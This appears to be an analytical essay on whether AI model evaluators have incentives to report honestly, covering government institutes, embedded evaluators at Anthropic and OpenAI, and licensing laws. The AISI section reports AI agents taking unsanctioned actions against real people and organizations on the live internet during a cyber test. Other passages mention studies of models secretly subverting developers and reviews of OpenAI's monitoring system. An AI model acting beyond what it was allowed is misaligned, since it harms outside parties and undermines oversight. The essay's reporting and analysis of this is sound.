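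The two cases suggest that f is probably not close to 1 for carelessness or a disputed method while the market is growing. They are much weaker evidence about proven dishonesty, which neither case involved. A customer may forgive a badly configured network because the firm can fix it, but a firm that has invented results has no comparable fix.

A low f would greatly weaken the deterrent that a large valuation seems to provide. With Irregular's $370 million valuation and a one-in-five chance of exposure, the bond is $37 million if exposure destroys half the company's value, but $3.7 million if it destroys a twentieth. If V is only the $7.5 million that Irregular's existing revenue might support, losing a twentieth makes the bond $75,000, less than one engineer's yearly salary.

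## The British and American government institutes, and public contracts

Taxpayers fund two important evaluators, the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Both test frontier models, often before release. Politicians would decide what either institute lost over a discredited finding, because neither relies on donors or shareholders. Since 2025, politicians have renamed both institutes and changed what they work on, for reasons mostly unrelated to the accuracy of their results.

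### Budgets and legal footing

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and the government set aside £240 million for it in June 2025. In a memorandum to Parliament in May 2026, DSIT (2026) put AISI's research budget for 2026–27 at £60 million, £9 million (13 percent) less than the year before. The government has fixed DSIT's capital budgets, which include research, for the four years to 2029–30, so the £240 million is probably £60 million a year over that period. DSIT does not treat the research figures as a firm commitment, and ministers can move money during the year.

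In October 2026, the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's budget to about £100 million a year.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency, is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts this at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives AISI almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press figure fits DSIT's £60 million (roughly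 $80 million) better. At $350,000 each, the middle of METR's advertised range for researchers, CAISI's whole budget would pay 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

According to the budget text quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research, but "up to" $10 million of it on CAISI, so CAISI could receive less than $10 million.

No statute protects CAISI either. President Biden created its predecessor by executive order in 2023. In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the work needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

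Both institutes depend on developers' consent for access. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary subscribers cannot get. AISI also tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and DSIT says AISI has tested more than 30 models. Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model or to act on the results. In October 2026, the British government promised stronger protections against AI threats, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

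### Whose loss it would be

The formula for franchise value, V = kR / (r + h), fits a public institute badly. R is easy to find because it is the budget, but nobody pays that budget as a price for trustworthy tests, and an institute that misled its readers would not lose sales. If the government closed AISI, the public would lose a tester, but no owner would lose an investment, and the government could spend the £60 million on something else.

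The staff might even earn more if they left. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that people with the skills to test models could easily make more money in the private sector. If we count only salaries, k, the share of income above what the next best use would bring, is therefore near zero, as at METR.

A public institute can still lose its budget and remit, which ministers and legislators set; its access to models, which developers grant; and its leaders, whom politicians appoint. Few of these people are well placed to judge whether a test was sound, and most have other interests in the result.

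Suppose a director values the job at $100,000 a year more than the next best one, and has a 10 percent chance each year of losing it for reasons unrelated to accuracy. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the job is worth about $667,000 to the director. If misreporting had a one-in-five chance of being exposed, and exposure meant certain dismissal, the expected loss would be about $133,000. If the yearly chance of losing the job anyway were 80 percent, the expected loss would fall below $24,000.

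An 80 percent chance is plausible. CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that his successor resigned after three months. The head of NIST then took over as acting director. A director who expects to lose the post soon has little reason to protect a reputation for accuracy in it, and more reason to please whoever can end the appointment.

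How much a public institute loses from an unwelcome finding depends on the government's interests as well as the developer's. NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas in March, and the first two were to support the adoption of AI across the American economy and to encourage the use of American AI abroad. A finding that an American model was dangerous would make both harder, while a finding that a Chinese model was insecure would help with the second. CAISI therefore has more to fear from the finding about the American model, even if both are equally sound.

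The British government has commercial interests too. In February 2025, one press release announced both AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the economy. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a separate government biosecurity program up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. That is more than the new money for AISI. The ministers who set AISI's budget might worry about losing those credits after a damaging report, although AISI would not lose them.

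### Steady money, unsteady remits

The yearly risk h is the chance that an evaluator's income ends regardless of what the evaluator does. These institutes' funding has been steadier than the work it pays for.

CAISI kept its $10 million through a change of president. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, NIST (2025) proposed to cut its spending by about $628 million, or 43 percent, to $831.9 million. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion instead, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding again the next year. In Britain, the 13 percent cut came before the promise of £120 million.

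Both institutes date from 2023, and neither has lost its funding since. If each had a 10 percent risk of losing it every year, the chance of both lasting three years would have been about one in two. At 20 percent, it would have been about one in four. The record is therefore consistent with a value of h similar to METR's, but also with a considerably higher one.

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, also said that its work "won't change". Both statements could be roughly true if the institute had done little work on bias, but a researcher hired to study bias would still have had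 good reason to look for another job.

The American institute dropped "Safety" from its name in June 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. He kept the evaluations of dangerous capabilities but added tasks such as assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against burdensome regulation abroad. By October 2026, the government had renamed the institute again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name probably reflects an executive order, described in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, that directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

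In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. This was a more serious change than the new name, which does little harm by itself. By August, members of Congress were asking for an explanation. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, and that a White House official had blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

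If we count the halt to publication as the end of CAISI's work for the public, the two institutes have had one such ending in about six combined years. That suggests a yearly risk of roughly 17 percent, although an estimate based on a single event is very uncertain.

The halt also weakens the bond in a way that h does not capture. It sharply lowers p, the chance that misreporting comes to light, because outside researchers can't find flaws in an assessment they have never seen. Officials may still see the results, but they might lack the skills to notice a mistake.

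### An accident in AISI's own tests

AISI's conduct came under public scrutiny in August 2026, when it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations during one of its cybersecurity evaluations. Shivam reported in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI had run the evaluation 122 times on seven models between July 25 and 28, partly to compare a new practice network with an older one. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

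AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse so that it could measure what the models could do. It therefore could not claim, as Irregular had, that it did not know its tests were connected to the internet. AISI's lapse was in supervision. Its security staff noticed suspicious traffic on July 28, the last day of the tests, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI then promised to add real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Readers might have expected a government laboratory that tests models' hacking skills to have both already.

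AISI disclosed the incident about a week after discovering it. It named the models, counted the actions and published a technical report with extracts from the agents' reasoning. It also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behavior. It has found no resulting real-world harm. In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation of why the models behaved as they did, and Anthropic did its own analysis.

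AISI disclosed the incident promptly and in detail, but it would have struggled to keep it quiet. A stranger had already publicly challenged some of the agents' activity, and both developers had an interest in learning what their models had done. For an incident of this kind, p was probably far above the one in five in the invented example. AISI's openness in August is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a flaw that outsiders could not see.

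On September 1, four weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. This had not happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The reported reasons point to American policy, although the timing might suggest a punishment. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. OpenAI, whose model had also misbehaved in July, had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

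By October 12, AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was confident that this would continue, but told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI can therefore lose access because of a foreign government's decision, even if its tests are good and the developer is willing to provide its models.

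The government promised the £120 million less than three months after the disclosure. That is twice AISI's research budget for the year, so AISI kept the government's financial support despite the incident. The industry body techUK had asked for the increase, and ministers announced it amid public concern about dangerous behavior by AI agents during tests. AISI's accident was an example of that behavior, so ministers could see it as a mistake by AISI and still conclude that Britain needed more of AISI's work.

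Spending a far smaller sum on outside review may do more for accuracy. DSIT sought a review of AISI's methods for assessing risk, and its *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies* records bids of about £64,000, roughly a tenth of a percent of AISI's yearly research budget. Such a review could catch a weak method before an accident or leak exposed it, particularly if DSIT published the result.

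### Governments as buyers

Governments also pay outsiders to evaluate models. In 2025, the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, invited bids for €9,080,000 of technical assistance. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* explains that the contractors would help the Office monitor whether developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Five of the six lots cover categories of risk, such as chemical and biological threats, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

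Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced that the Office had chosen it and its partners to develop risk models and evaluations for sociotechnical risks. METR's small contract with the Office may or may not come from the same tender.

The average lot is worth about €1.5 million, or around €500,000 a year over three years. That could support a small team but would be only a few percent of METR's yearly income. A contract's length also affects how well it works as a bond. Klein and Leffler's argument about a known last sale applies to any contract with a fixed end and no prospect of another. Technopolis has such a prospect, because it had already helped the Office prepare its code of practice for developers. A consultancy that depends on repeat public contracts has a lot to lose if it misleads a regular client.

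AISI's Challenge Fund offers outside researchers £5 million in grants, with up to £200,000 for each project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. A grant of that size would matter to a university team, but an established evaluator could lose it without much trouble.

Once a government has signed a contract or awarded a grant, the money is probably steadier than a donation that must be renewed each year. Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI varied widely from year to year, while CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million. But the next contract depends on whether the government still wants the work. A new minister can drop a subject, as Kyle did with bias, and every evaluator paid to study it would then lose that income at the same time. An evaluator with several donors is less vulnerable to one person changing their mind.

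Misconduct can also end public funding, and governments have a sanction that donors lack. EU financial rules allow the Commission to exclude a supplier guilty of grave professional misconduct from later contracts with any EU institution. For a consultancy with many public clients, that could cost far more than the €1.5 million lot in which the misconduct took place. For an evaluator like METR, which relies mainly on donations, the exclusion itself would cost little, though its donors would probably want to know why it happened.

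The AI Office also has a stronger reason than most donors to check what it buys. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model for an evaluation, so its contractors don't have to rely on a developer's goodwill as AISI and CAISI do. A developer that the Commission penalizes can challenge the evidence in court, where its lawyers will look for flaws in the contractor's tests. That scrutiny could expose an invented danger, but if the contractor missed a real one, the Commission would have no case to bring and the tests would not be examined in court.

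## Anthropic's paid evaluator and OpenAI's access agreements

The European Commission can demand access to a model, but most evaluators have to negotiate for it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic hired part of a large consultancy, and two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four much smaller organizations. After an unwelcome finding, the consultancy could lose Anthropic's business, while the four organizations working with OpenAI could mainly lose access.

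### A consultancy with $74 billion in revenue

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that staff of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic. Their job is to test models and safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic promised them access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe models during training and talk to its staff.

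Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That is $200 million a year from each, or 20 times CAISI's budget. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's share will go to Accenture as fees. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly because of its "importance and urgency", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet. If every developer paid a levy into a common fund and independent trustees chose the evaluators, Anthropic would pay the same amount whether or not it liked Accenture's report.

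Accenture is by far the largest company to take up this work. Accenture (2026) reported revenue of $74.2 billion for the year to August, about 3,000 times the middle estimate of METR's yearly income. According to Infobae's *Accenture gana un 9% más al cierre de su año fiscal 2026* (2026), its net profit was $8.37 billion, and its shares closed at $183.37 the day before its results came out. Dividing the profit by Accenture's earnings of $13.56 per share gives about 617 million shares, so the company was worth about $113 billion at that price.

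By DeAngelo's reasoning, Accenture should be very hard to intimidate. Even $200 million a year in fees from Anthropic would be less than 0.3 percent of its revenue. But her argument requires a discredited finding to drive away other clients too, and a bank that hired Accenture to run its payroll software would learn little about that software from a flawed test of Claude. The share of its value that Accenture would lose, f, could therefore be tiny. If f were 1 percent, the loss would be $1.1 billion, and a one-in-five chance of exposure would make the bond about $226 million.

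Accenture's planned $1 billion investment could give it more to lose from a discredited finding if the money goes into test methods that would be worth little after a scandal. But Accenture could move its engineers to other projects, so it would recover part of the investment. It would also lose some of the investment if Anthropic ended the arrangement, unless other developers hired it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

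### Testing Claude and selling it

Accenture also makes money by helping other companies use Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The deal runs for three years, but the companies did not disclose the sums (Szkutak, 2025, *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*). Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Accenture also sells a cybersecurity platform it launched with Anthropic.

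This business could greatly increase a, the expected cost of publishing an unwelcome finding. Suppose that Accenture earns $1 billion a year from work connected with Claude and $200 million a year in evaluation fees. At its operating margin of 15.4 percent, the profits are $154 million and $31 million. If we treat those profits as the premium, with r and h totaling 0.2 as in the invented example, a one-in-four chance of losing the evaluation fees has an expected cost of about $39 million. If the commercial business is at risk too, the expected cost rises to $231 million. That is slightly more than the $226 million bond, so Accenture would have about as much to lose from offending this client as from misreporting.

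Unlike an evaluator that only tests models, Accenture could lose business over a bad finding even if Anthropic took the news well. A finding that Claude hides its mistakes could make a hospital or bank hesitate to install it, and Accenture would then lose the installation work.

Anthropic needs Accenture to bring Claude to large companies, so ending the partnership would hurt both. A one-in-four chance of a complete break may be too high. Anthropic could give the next joint product to a rival consultancy, which would cost Accenture less than a complete break but would be easier to explain as an ordinary business decision. Accenture could also steer customers toward other models. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That makes it less dependent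 on Anthropic, but if it ever evaluates OpenAI, it will have the same conflict there.

Separating Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Claude services would help with the conflict of interest, especially if someone outside the commercial business had final approval of reports. Neither company's press release addressed the conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

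### Four agreements on November 16

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its access agreements of November 16. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that specializes in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), but the agreements offered less.

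The table includes Faculty for comparison. The details of OpenAI's agreements come from statements by OpenAI and Apollo, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, and from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Duration | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (at Anthropic) | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Investment planned over five years | Rules not settled in September |
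| Apollo Research | No fee reported; Apollo generally charges for contract work | Selected models, training data and records; approved employees | Four months, with six people | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Goodfire | No fee reported | Training runs and the internal workings of models | No end date reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings; OpenAI redacts confidential material |
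| METR | METR | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a second assessment under discussion | Public findings after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce | No fee reported | OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Into 2027 | Public findings after OpenAI redacts confidential material |

OpenAI has compensated earlier assessors with money or subsidized computing. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarized OpenAI's policy, reports that payment never depends on the results. That rules out a bonus for favorable results, but a critical report could still lead to less work for the assessor.

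METR decides for itself what to look for within the chosen training run, which covers reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model improves by trial and error. Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. OpenAI has more reason to care about that study than about most technical tests, because Transluce could find that managers ignored the results of a sound test.

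Apollo will investigate four claims about subversion, which means a model secretly working against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Six people working for four months is two person-years of work, or about $700,000 in salaries at $350,000 a year. When Anthropic admitted six METR researchers in October, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The objection also applies to Apollo's team, although four specific claims are easier to investigate than a whole laboratory.

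Apollo can examine only the models and periods that OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI may also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Some of these limits are legitimate, since an evaluator who works for several developers could carry secrets from one to another.

Under the redaction rule, OpenAI can't remove one of Apollo's findings just because it looks bad, but it can remove confidential evidence behind the finding. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. But if the missing evidence pointed to a flaw in Apollo's method, outsiders would have trouble finding the flaw. That reduces p, the chance that a false finding comes to light.

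Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, though readers might not learn what the statement was.

These terms are better than the ones METR accepted in the summer. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 to examine its monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The summary, published on October 22, described several flaws in the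 monitoring system.

OpenAI signed with METR again 25 days later, so METR did not lose its access over that criticism. The criticism was fairly easy for OpenAI to accept, since OpenAI said it had already fixed the flaws that affected its deployed safeguards and that the findings had improved its system. A report that OpenAI should not release its next model would be a harder test of whether METR can criticize OpenAI and keep its access.

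### Goodfire and a possible buyer

According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part in the program looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of what it produces.

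For Goodfire's owners, the possibility of another offer could matter more than any fee. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that OpenAI will bid again, for $1 billion more than they think the company is worth to them on its own. If publishing an unwelcome finding would halve that chance, it would cost them $50 million in expected value. No one would need to threaten them, because they would know that buyers prefer companies they get along with.

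The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's owners care about more than the sale price, though they may have expected a better price later. Either way, the $5 billion is a poor estimate of Goodfire's franchise value as an evaluator, because OpenAI was presumably interested in its technology and researchers, which would still be useful even if one of Goodfire's public findings were discredited.

### What free tokens are worth

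METR refuses developers' money but accepts free tokens from them. The amount is not public, but list prices and an assumed level of use give a rough value. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

An evaluator that tests ten models a year might run an AI agent on 200 tasks for each model, ten times per task. Because agents reread their instructions and earlier work at every step, each run might read 10 million tokens and write 200,000. At $50 for reading and $5 for writing per run, the tests would cost $110,000 per model, or $1.1 million a year.

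The staff also use models in their own work. If 40 people each used 15 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens a day, 250 days a year, that would cost $100 per person per day, or another $1 million a year. The evaluator would then receive about $2.1 million a year in free tokens, enough to pay six researchers $350,000 each.

This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Developers charge much less for text that a model has recently read, which could cut the bill by more than half, while longer tasks or more attempts would raise it. A developer pays less than the list price to supply the tokens, so it can give an evaluator something valuable fairly cheaply.

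An evaluator that lost its free tokens could buy tokens for the public models, assuming the developer still accepted it as a customer, but it could not buy early access to an unreleased model, a version from the middle of training, or a developer's internal monitoring records. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

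### When a true report costs more than a false one

The hypothetical evaluator from the beginning had a franchise value of $30 million and a one-in-five chance of losing half of it, which gave a bond of $3 million. Suppose it also receives $2 million a year in free tokens, which are worth $10 million in total at the same rates. If it also lost half of that value when disgraced, the bond would rise to $4 million.

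One developer supplies half the evaluator's tokens. It also accounts for 40 percent of the franchise value, because donors are paying for research on its unreleased models. If that developer ended the relationship, the evaluator would lose $12 million of franchise value and $5 million of tokens. If an unwelcome finding carried a one-in-four chance of that, the evaluator's expected loss would be $4.25 million.

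| What the evaluator publishes | What it could lose | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false reassurance | $20 million, half its franchise value and free tokens | 1 in 5 | $4 million |
| A true, unwelcome finding | $17 million, one developer's access and tokens | 1 in 4 | $4.25 million |

The true finding therefore costs the evaluator slightly more than a false one, even though the evaluator takes no fee and has no bonus to gain from lying. This result depends heavily on how likely the developer is to retaliate by withdrawing access, and a slightly lower chance would reverse it. The true finding would cost $3.4 million if the chance were one in five, and $1.7 million if it were one in ten.

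Expelling an assessor for an accurate but critical report would also hurt the developer. OpenAI announced its four assessors by name, so journalists would notice if one of them left just before publishing such a report. The embarrassment would probably be greatest now, because California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, accusing it of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. Expelling an assessor for telling the truth would give OpenAI's critics more evidence. If OpenAI publicly punished METR or Apollo for honesty, that organization might attract new donors or customers, which would reduce *a* further.

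I think this is a good reason to expect few dramatic expulsions.

But a developer has less conspicuous options. Apollo's agreement lasts four months, and OpenAI can decline to renew it without giving a reason, or say that it wanted a fresh team or found an evaluator with more relevant skills. A short pilot that could lead to a longer one therefore gives Apollo a reason to keep OpenAI happy. Apollo already hopes for more, since it called the pilot a first step toward broader access.

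A developer can also limit an evaluator's time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra and then allowed only four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment as a result. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluations, states that an independent evaluator often needs at least 20 business days. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was punishing SecureBio. But punishment could look the same, because releases are often rushed and outside testers commonly get only 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research.

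SecureBio disclosed the shortened test period because it follows AEF-1, which includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation. If every evaluator reported the days and data it received from each developer, it would be easier to spot a developer reducing either one after a critical report. Without such records, developers keep most of their advantage over evaluators. Kokotajlo, the independent mission director on Apollo's board, told NPR in the autumn that developers "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Apollo signed OpenAI's terms a few weeks later.

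### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

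OpenAI disputed the explanation and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing contracts with them. It signed those contracts the next month. They are consistent with its statement but don't settle the dispute, because a company can want outside evaluations and still punish employees for talking to evaluators without permission. Outsiders would need to know what the employees shared to judge whether they broke a reasonable rule.

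Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage others from talking. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees often know about problems that don't appear in any document, so if they talk less, a false reassurance would be less likely to be exposed. If the chance of exposure in the example fell from one in five to one in ten, the bond would fall from $4 million to $2 million, while the cost of publishing the truth would stay at $4.25 million.

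Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also limits its conversations with employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may question, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee could therefore hardly warn Apollo about a manager in confidence.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

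### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

By then, evaluators had proposed some standards. On September 18, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter lists five conditions, which the table applies to both arrangements.

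| Condition | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: full editorial control, no ownership or governance by developers, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on findings | Fails because of Accenture's other business with Anthropic | METR comes closest; Goodfire is hardest to judge |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Met only with the help of others, such as METR | Four evaluators, but all focus on alignment and safeguards |
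| Openness about methods, access and findings, with limited redaction | Rules not settled in September | Partly met; OpenAI can keep supporting evidence out of public reports |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic controls the fees | METR's funding is safe from OpenAI, but its access is not |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Promised in similar terms | Not met |

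Accenture fails the independence condition even if Faculty's work is excellent. It could end the conflict by giving up either the evaluations or its wider business with Anthropic, and the evaluations are probably worth much less to it. That makes Accenture an odd choice for a developer that wants an evaluator with no other interest in the result. Anthropic may have accepted the conflict because Accenture could supply staff quickly and the field otherwise consists of a few dozen small organizations.

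Whether Goodfire has a conflict of interest depends on whether OpenAI pays for its software or services on a significant scale. A rejected takeover does not create a conflict, because OpenAI doesn't own the company. Apollo would have a conflict if OpenAI bought its monitoring software.

The Forum would allow redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Apollo's agreement is similar in spirit, since OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. But the signatories also wanted prompt, unfiltered communication with the developer's board and candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. OpenAI's list of approved employees falls well short of the conversations they wanted.

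Several people connected with OpenAI's assessors signed the letter in a personal capacity, including Kokotajlo, Transluce's chief executive Jacob Steinhardt and Charles Foster of METR's policy staff. Two months later, their organizations accepted terms that didn't meet the letter's conditions. The organizations may have judged that four imperfect assessments were better than none, and they can still ask for more next time. The conditions would also bring evaluators more work and steadier funding, so developers have some reason to treat them as an opening offer. But if organizations whose leaders publicly called these conditions a minimum couldn't get them from OpenAI, an evaluator with less standing would probably have done worse.

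Most proposals for making evaluators independent focus on money. Pooled funding would help Accenture more than METR, which already covers its own costs. METR would benefit more from a guarantee that a developer couldn't shorten or narrow its access after a critical report. In the invented example, a firm guarantee would remove nearly all of the $4.25 million cost of publishing the truth, at least until the guarantee was about to expire.

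## Licences and registers that an evaluator could lose

A law could guarantee evaluators the access they have struggled to negotiate, but it could also give them a licence to lose. If developers must buy evaluations and only a few organizations are licensed to sell them, a licence is worth a lot, and a regulator can revoke it even if no donor or client has objected.

Four measures from 2026 move in this direction. In September, California's governor signed SB 813, which lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) as expert assessors of AI risk, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Illinois has enacted SB 315, formally the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires yearly audits of large developers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would license IVOs and make the largest developers hire them. The table draws on the legal texts in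 GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Measure | Who must buy | Who chooses and pays | Independence required | What the evaluator risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Nobody | The developer, at market rates | Freedom from the client's control; no pay tied to results | Suspension or loss of its designation |
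| AB 1405 | Nobody | Left open | No interest likely to impair its judgment; no auditing of its own work | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, from 2028 | The developer | No financial interest in either direction; no pay tied to results | No stated penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer chooses and presumably pays | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | Loss of its licence; lawsuits only over willful misconduct |

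Only the FRONTIER Act combines a requirement to buy evaluations with a requirement that evaluators hold a licence to sell them, and it is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before a House committee.

### California's designation and register

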